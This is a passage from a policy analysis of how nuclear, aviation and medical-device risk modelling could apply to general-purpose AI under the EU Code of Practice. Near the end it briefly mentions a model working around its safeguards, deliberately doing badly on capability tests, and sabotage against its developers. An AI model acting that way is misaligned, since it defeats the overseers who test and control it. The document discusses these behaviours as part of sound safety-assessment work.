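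Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures but think the models can help people set priorities. That would fit experience with nuclear risk models, where rankings have been more reliable than totals. The artefact shows that a ranking of these scenarios could also be wrong, unless the same people estimate the risk with and without AI in the same way.

#### Benchmarks that no longer reach far enough

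The study's "best models as of October 2025" included one that was already out of date, OpenAI's o3. For Cybench, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55%. For BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, the best score they could find was 12.5%, from an agent running o3.

They also had to convert this score into a single level of difficulty. The agent had found five of the 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113 and treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, whose ranks add up to 105. The agent therefore counted as unable to find a moderately hard flaw, although it had found one of the hardest in the set. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that missing scores for newer models probably led them to underestimate the risk.

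Both AI models are now several generations old. The study treated a model that solves every task as a future case, but by early 2026 Anthropic's newest models could solve nearly all of Cybench, one of its two benchmarks. Once a model solves every task, the score cannot rise any further, so the risk estimate cannot rise either, even if the next model is much more capable. A provider using this method would need new benchmarks and a new round of expert estimates for each.

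#### What the cyber models leave out

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they use a modified open model. This amounts to setting the probability that safeguards fail to 1, as IEC 62304 does for software failure. The assumption is cautious and removes the need to predict how well safeguards will hold. But it prevents the risk models from showing how much a provider's safeguards reduce the risk, a comparison the Code requires in the Model Report. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gains access. The risk models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and improvements that defenders might make in response to AI.

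According to Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti and John Halstead estimated how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. There is even less evidence to check such an estimate against. The absence of attacks does set an upper limit on their rate. Thirty years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, a constant rate above about one every ten years. That limit is too high to be reassuring, and it is based on a period before AI could help attackers.

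### What providers publish

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code. They send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so it may have seen more risk modelling than the public has. In their published frameworks, the companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decide which safeguards each threshold requires, and test whether a new model has reached one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to describing a harm. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition gives a severity but no probability. When OpenAI released o1, it published many separate measurements of the model's biological capabilities, but Murray and colleagues point out that it did not translate them into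 real-world risk.

In a trial reported in May 2025, Anthropic measured one step of a pathway to harm quite directly by having participants draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those without AI scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. This is better evidence than a benchmark because it compares people with and without the model. A risk model would also need estimates of how many people might try to acquire such weapons and how often a better plan leads to a working one.

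Some of Google's most developed published work concerns cyberattacks. Researchers at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 real incidents to choose representative attacks. They asked experts which steps take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, then tested how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of each step because that approach applies to more kinds of risk. Resource use may be easier to measure, though, and it shows a provider where a safeguard would hinder an attacker most.

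Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which resemble the assurance cases that the FDA recommends for infusion pumps. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model because the people writing a safety case do not set out to find every scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues add that companies may define a system's use so narrowly that important risks fall outside the safety case. A risk model could supply the evidence for a safety case's claim that the company has looked for all the main hazards.

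Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, from October 2025, is probably the closest thing to a risk model that a provider has published. The company described several ways Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes, and argued that each was unlikely. It judged the overall risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and gave no probabilities. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument for it. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports that cover threats, capabilities and safeguards together.

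Independent ratings of the companies' frameworks have been low. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, based on how well they identify, analyse and treat risks and how they organise responsibility for them. These scores predate the enforcement of the Code and later changes to the frameworks. SaferAI also favours companies that use the kind of risk modelling it develops, so the scores reflect how closely the companies follow that approach more than how safe their models are.

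### What experienced reviewers would ask for

Reviewers from the three older regimes would find different gaps in this work. The table gives the additions they would probably consider most urgent:

| Attempt | For a PSA | For an aircraft assessment | For an ISO 14971 file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues' procedure | A total across scenarios, and evidence that separate teams get similar results | Proof that safeguards do not share a weakness | Criteria for acceptable risk, set before the assessment |
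| SaferAI's cyber models | Human experts for every scenario, and branches for safeguards that work or fail | Severity classes based on deaths and injuries as well as money | Tests of each safeguard, and an evaluation of all the remaining risk together |
| Providers' published frameworks | Complete pathways from capability to harm, with estimates and ranges | Thresholds defined by the effect on people | A record that links every hazard to a safeguard and a test |

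Some of these additions require only more work. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the criteria for acceptable risk to whoever uses their results, and a provider could write those criteria before its assessors begin. For simplicity, SaferAI expressed all harm in dollars, even harm from attacks on the power grid. An aircraft reviewer would object because an outage that kills hospital patients belongs in a different severity class from one that only costs money. SaferAI could classify these outcomes without new data.

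Evaluating all the remaining risk would be harder. The nine cyber models cover selected parts of the field, and Murray and colleagues say that covering much more of it accurately would take many more models. ISO 14971 allows expert judgment for this evaluation, but the experts would still have to consider attacks that none of the nine models describes.

The NRC's criteria for new methods may be a fairer test, since they do not require a track record. Both research groups state what their method is for, identify its assumptions and document it well enough for others to criticise. Both would struggle to meet the requirements for relevant data and reproducible results. SaferAI concedes that no objective data connect a benchmark score to an increase in real attacks, which is why it has to ask experts. Reproducibility would be easier to test, because two teams could separately apply the same method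 to the same AI model and compare their hazards, pathways and estimates, as the European Commission had teams do for reactor systems in the 1980s.

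## Which elements carry over to general-purpose AI and which need failure data

Most of what nuclear, aviation and medical device regulators require of a risk model does not depend on failure data. The table starts with the elements an AI provider could adopt now and ends with those that need failure data.

| Element | Reactors | Aircraft | Medical devices | What it rests on | Can general-purpose AI meet it now? |
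|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written pathways to harm | Event trees and fault trees, with the reasoning in writing | Functional hazard assessment, then an analysis of causes | A hazard, a chain of events and a hazardous situation for each harm | Knowledge of the technology and its users | Yes, though the list will be incomplete |
| Severity classes | Core damage and large early release | Five classes, by effect on the aircraft and people | Levels that the manufacturer defines | Definitions | Yes |
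| Treatment of dependence | Shared equipment in the fault trees, plus common cause failures | Failures count as one unless the manufacturer shows they are independent | A review of how safeguards affect one another | Study of the design | Yes, by assuming dependence |
| Justified choice of method | An endorsed standard, or a review of the new method | Industry guidelines, or an alternative the authority accepts | Free choice within a fixed process | Written argument | Yes |
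| Stated uncertainty | Ranges and sensitivity studies | Extra caution where data are poor | Separate criteria for risks nobody can estimate | Analysts' candour | Yes |
| Independent review | Peer review, which the regulator can audit | The certifying authority, which can delegate work to the manufacturer | A notified body or the FDA, for riskier devices | Qualified outsiders with access | Partly, because few reviewers exist |
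| Regular updating | A living PSA | New analysis when the design changes | A file the manufacturer maintains while the device is in use | Monitoring and staff time | Yes |
| Expert estimates of rare events | Structured elicitation | Rare; the manufacturer may have to assume the event happens | Qualitative judgment | Experts with relevant evidence | Partly, for ranges and rankings |
| Component failure rates | Plant and industry records | Service records | Tests and repair records, where they exist | Many failures of similar parts in known conditions | Only for some safeguards, in tests |
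| Common cause parameters | Beta factors or similar figures | Not required | Not required | Counts of joint failures | Only for known attacks, in tests |
| Numerical limits for rare disasters | 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ core damage accidents per reactor-year | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | None | Failure rates, and a model that combines them | No |

### Elements that need no failure history

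The Code already covers some of the first seven rows. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, the Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for release would no longer hold. The provider must update the report if a near miss undermines that case, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. Operators of newer US reactors must upgrade their PSA only every four years, so the Code is stricter about updates than nuclear regulation is.

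Severity classes are easy to define for attacks that kill people or cut off electricity, but harder to define for harmful manipulation, which may injure nobody. A provider could class such harms by how many people they affect and whether they are reversible, since the Code treats irreversibility as one mark of a systemic risk. It should not use the Code's incident-reporting deadlines as a severity scale, because they allow five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

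Nuclear analysts need failure data to choose a beta factor for dependence, but aviation's rule needs none, and a provider can also measure some dependence directly. Suppose two filters protect a model and, in testing, each lets through 100 of the same 10,000 attacks. If the filters were independent, about one attack would get past both. If 60 do, the pair lets through 60 times as many attacks as the provider would have calculated by assuming independence, and the second filter stops only 40 of the 100 that pass the first. The test covers only attacks that the testers thought of, so the provider should still count the two filters as one safeguard against new attacks.

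Independent review is the weakest of these elements in practice. The Code calls for independent external evaluators in many model evaluations, and defines them as people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. It does not call for such evaluators to review the risk model, and requires external assurance of risk management only "as appropriate". Few people have built a risk model of a general-purpose AI model, but reviewers do not all need that experience. Reactor or aircraft analysts could check the logic, and biologists and security specialists could judge whether the pathways are realistic.

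### Where experts have to supply the numbers

No one has data on how many groups will try to misuse the next AI model, or how many will continue after a first failure. A provider that wants numbers for these steps of its risk model has to ask experts and then decide whether their estimates are good enough to use.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that analysts give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. Analysts should instead report that the evidence does not support an estimate. Many estimates in this field would fail that test. The range for ransomware losses in SaferAI's study spanned a factor of about 200, and the range for the largest pipe breaks in pressurised water reactors spanned a factor of more than 2,000.

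The cut-off suits Mengesha and colleagues' question of whether a harm is growing from year to year, because a very wide range cannot show that. But a provider has to make a release decision however wide the range is, and a wide range is still useful if its top is acceptable or its bottom is unacceptable. Otherwise, the provider can judge the risk by the severity of the harm, as ISO 14971 requires when the probability cannot be estimated.

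The Code also provides a way to test a provider's forecasting. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and may express this as a probability distribution. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the companies and the AI Office discussed such forecasts. These forecasts can be checked within a few years, unlike an estimate of a catastrophe. If a provider gave ten events a 10% chance each and five of them happened, the AI Office would have good reason to distrust its other probabilities. A good score would be weaker evidence that those probabilities are reliable, because someone who can predict AI progress may know little about terrorists.

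### The failure data that AI has

Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the root cause, any safeguards that failed and any related pattern of near misses, which makes them very useful for describing pathways to harm. But in Zacherl's text of the Code, the reports have no entry for how much people had used the model, so the AI Office cannot calculate a failure rate from them alone.

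California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a confidential channel for reports of critical safety incidents. It also receives summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law. The office must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. New York's reporting law takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that both states' laws cover only a handful of developers and a narrow set of extreme events, and that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports companies file there.

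Public databases are broader but less reliable. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from media reports, held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that it grew by fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and by 362 in 2025. Journalists favour sudden, dramatic events, and the databases over-represent events reported in English. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

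Mengesha and colleagues show how much an incident count depends on the definition of an incident. They searched the database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts in US users, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, most of which presumably come from the composites. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is therefore sixfold if entries are counted, and at least 5,000-fold if conversations are counted.

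### What the data lack

#### The amount of use

Even the sixfold increase might not mean the systems had become more dangerous. If people had three times as many conversations of this kind in 2025, and journalists were twice as likely to report each case, the number of entries would rise sixfold with no change in the systems' behaviour.

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. The problem largely doesn't arise for self-driving cars, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. For AI in hospitals, one could divide the number of injured patients by the number of outputs the AI produces, decisions it informs, or patients whose care involves it. Each choice gives a different rate, just as the insulin pump's risk was "remote" per use and "frequent" over ten years. For AI-assisted cyberattacks,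 the natural denominator is the number of malicious attempts, but attackers try to hide them.

Providers' own logs would help most. A provider can count requests, refusals and banned accounts. CADE reports that at a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office explained to signatories how such analysis can contribute to risk assessment. But the logs don't record what users do with an answer after they leave, and a provider that publishes its model for download has no logs for the copies that other people run.

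#### A model that stays the same

Suppose a provider has perfect logs, and its model answers a billion requests a day without contributing to a catastrophe in its first 100 days on the market. By the zero-failure bound, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 catastrophes per 100 billion requests. At a billion requests a day, that still allows up to 0.03 catastrophes a day, or about 11 a year, even though the bound looks better than the aviation limit.

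The number of requests does not affect this result. If the model had answered ten times as many requests, the limit per request would be ten times lower, but there would be ten times as many requests each year. Only more time without a catastrophe lowers the annual figure. To rule out a rate above one catastrophe a century, the provider would need 300 years without one, using the same model in the same conditions, and providers replace their models every few months. Earlier models' records count as prior evidence, but a more capable successor may be dangerous because it can do things they could not.

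#### Conditions that stay the same

Predicting risk from past failure rates also requires the future to resemble the past. Suppose attackers made a million attempts to get past a safeguard and 1,000 of them (0.1%) succeeded. Then somebody publishes a new trick, and 5,000 of the next 10,000 attempts succeed. An analyst who adds the new results to the old ones gets a success rate of about 0.6%, even though the next attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding.

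The Bayesian updating that works for diesel generators would lead to the same mistake, because the large record from before the trick would outweigh the small one after it. The analyst has to notice that conditions have changed and start again. Touzet and colleagues describe the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where attackers adapt to new defences and quickly make models built on past data obsolete. Records of attacks are most useful for spotting such a change early, so they need to include the date and technique of each attempt as well as the total.

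### Obstacles that more data would not remove

**Deliberate misuse.** Even a complete record of past attacks would not reveal what the next attacker will do. Reactor PSAs leave out malicious acts, so they provide no method for modelling misuse. A provider following aviation's default for unknown conditions would assume that a capable group tries to misuse the model. This assumption is strict for scenarios that few people have reason to attempt, but a provider with evidence that a scenario is unlikely could use that evidence instead.

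**General-purpose models have no fixed intended use.** An analysis under ISO 14971 begins with the device's intended use. People use general-purpose models for purposes their providers never considered, and other companies build them into products the providers have never seen. Sampling more conversations would show only current uses. A provider can partly avoid the problem by starting from the harm and working backwards. Aviation defines a failure condition by its effect for much the same reason. Working backwards is more manageable because there are far fewer ways to cause mass casualties than to use a chatbot.

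Reactor analysts use design drawings to work out, part by part, how a reactor can fail. General-purpose AI has no equivalent design description. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network does not break down into parts this way, despite years of research into its internal mechanisms. Touzet and colleagues add that regulators therefore cannot draw up a complete and stable list of credible accidents for designers to guard against.

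The system around the model does have a design, so filters, account checks, limits on what the model can access and staff who review alerts can all go into a fault tree. The provider could then assume that the model fails, as medical device manufacturers do for software under IEC 62304. The tree would show which combinations of failures in the outside safeguards would then lead to harm.

This works less well for loss of control, because the model may look for ways around the safeguards. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test that would reveal a dangerous ability. Unlike with valves, more tests of the same kind would then make the provider more confident in a wrong answer.

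### How much to borrow from older industries

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to combine deterministic and probabilistic requirements. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each uses a mix of both. Banks, for example, estimate the probability of losses but must also show supervisors that they could survive a fixed scenario such as a severe recession. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers would build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They argue that the probability of the gravest harms must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it.

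They accept that nobody can provide such a proof for current AI models and call for research into models whose safety can be verified. But requiring zero probability would also go further than the older regimes. A reactor designer shows that the plant survives a broken cooling pipe, but some accidents remain possible. Similarly, the rule against catastrophic single failures does not exclude a catastrophe caused by two failures at once.

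A more modest deterministic requirement is possible now. The AI Office could publish a short list of severe events, such as a widely shared trick that defeats the main filter, a stolen employee account, or the theft of the model. Each provider would have to show that its remaining safeguards would prevent the worst harms. The list would be incomplete, but the Office could revise it every year. Providers would not need to explain how the model works internally or estimate any probabilities.

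Others would require quantified risk models immediately. Wisakanto and colleagues make the best case for this, because they ask only for broad bands, not precise probabilities. They object that current assessments rest on unwritten assumptions, so outsiders cannot tell when one is no longer true. A company that releases a model has in effect decided that a catastrophe is unlikely enough. Unless it states how unlikely it thinks one is, nobody can challenge the decision or check it later.

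Sceptics have two objections, one of which is that AI is too unlike a reactor or an aircraft. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) looked to established sectors for ideas about AI standards, but warned that precise standards are difficult to write for such a new and complex technology, or for nonphysical harms such as discrimination. It treated general-purpose models as a separate problem. Even Wisakanto and colleagues, who favour borrowing from established sectors, compare modelling AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

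The other objection is that poor numbers do harm. A calculated probability looks like a measurement even when it comes from multiplying a few guesses, and a company that wants to release its model can adjust the guesses until the result is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues give the example of FAIR, a popular cybersecurity method that expresses risk as an expected loss in dollars. People who apply it often assume that its factors are independent and that extreme losses are rare, and both assumptions can make the worst losses look smaller than they are.

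SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, suggests a way to get most of the benefit of probabilities without this danger. It certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests of materials, so probabilistic assessments do not count towards certification. But engineers have used probabilities to study fires in new lithium-ion batteries, for which they did not yet have such evidence, and to decide how to improve the design.

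AI regulators could make the same distinction. Providers would have to estimate probabilities and use them to compare safeguards and choose what to study next, but a low estimate would not be enough to justify a release. This largely answers the objection about false precision, and it is close to how the NRC treats core damage frequency. It answers the first objection less well. If the greatest danger from AI is one that nobody has described, it will be missing from both the deterministic list and the probabilities, and the provider's only protection is a generous safety margin.

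### Draft European standards

European standards bodies are already borrowing from product safety. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, describes itself as following established principles of "product-safety-focused risk management". Its structure closely follows that of ISO 14971, from top management's policy on acceptable risk to the file the provider keeps. It also specifies no acceptable level of risk, so the provider sets its own criteria.

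For AI, the drafters expanded the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights, even if the victim never finds out, so a provider would have to assess unlawful surveillance as well as injuries. They also added "risk scenarios" to the chain from hazard to harm.

The draft is a poor substitute for the detail missing from Measure 3.3, for two reasons. First, it covers AI systems with an intended purpose, such as a program that screens job applicants, while the Code covers the general-purpose models underneath. Second, it uses a different definition of "state of the art". *AI Risk Management* follows the same tradition as ISO 14971 and defines the term as generally accepted good practice, with a note that this does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. Under the Code, the term means the forefront of research. If a company sells both a model and a product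 built on it, one risk modelling method could therefore satisfy the draft standard but fall short of the Code.

The draft is also some way from having legal effect. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a comment period for the German edition from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and the planned publication date of the European standard is 30 March 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must then review the standard before publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Even so, the draft shows that European committees can agree on a detailed risk management process for AI without failure data. A similar document for general-purpose models could keep the process and replace intended purpose with a list of harms.

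### A minimum content for a state-of-the-art AI risk model

No regulator has said what a risk model must contain to satisfy Measure 3.3. The following list is an inference from the three older regimes and from attempts so far to model AI risk. The Code does not require all of it.

1. **Scenarios.** Each runs from a cause to a harm to people, with reasons for every step. The provider explains why it left out any scenario that appears in a comparable provider's published work.
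2. **Severity.** The provider classes each scenario by its effect on people before estimating its likelihood. If a low class depends on staff or users reacting in time, the provider tests whether they do.
3. **Safeguards.** The model shows what happens when each safeguard fails. Two safeguards count as one unless tests show that the same attack does not defeat both.
4. **Origin of each number.** The provider labels every figure as measured, estimated by experts or assumed. A measured figure comes with the number of trials or amount of use, the dates and the version of the AI model. Where there is no evidence about whether anyone will attempt an attack, the provider assumes that somebody will.
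5. **Expert estimates.** The provider describes how it chose and questioned the experts, and reports their individual ranges, the method of combining them and their record on questions with known answers.
6. **Sensitivity.** The provider reports the risk with and without each main safeguard, and reruns the model with different values for any assumption that could change the decision.
7. **Acceptance.** The provider writes its criteria before it sees the results, including criteria for risks that nobody can estimate. A low probability alone is never enough.
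8. **Method.** The provider explains why it chose the method over the alternatives, and shows that it meets requirements like those the NRC applies to new methods.
9. **Review.** People who did not build the model check it, and the AI Office receives their findings together with the provider's replies.
10. **Updating.** The provider names the events that would make it revise the model, such as a near miss or a newly published attack, and keeps its old estimates so that others can compare them with what happened.

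Much of this is familiar to reactor engineers, but it would probably go beyond current best practice in AI, because no provider has published a risk model that comes close to covering the list. As providers caught up, the list would have to become stricter to stay ahead of best practice.

The main objection is the amount of work. SaferAI's experts had to give 100 estimates each for a single ransomware scenario, and a provider may have dozens of scenarios across the four risks the Code specifies. The nuclear standard limits the work by requiring detail only for whatever contributes most to the risk. A provider could likewise treat every scenario briefly and reserve expert panels and joint tests of safeguards for the most severe ones. A reviewer should then check the briefly treated scenarios most carefully, since a mistake there would be the least likely to be noticed.

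A provider could also meet all ten points on the list and still have a bad risk model. For example, it could be wrong about how many people want to build a biological weapon, and no reviewer could prove it. But the AI Office could see which assumption the result depends on, ask other experts about it, and require a safeguard that works even if the assumption is false.
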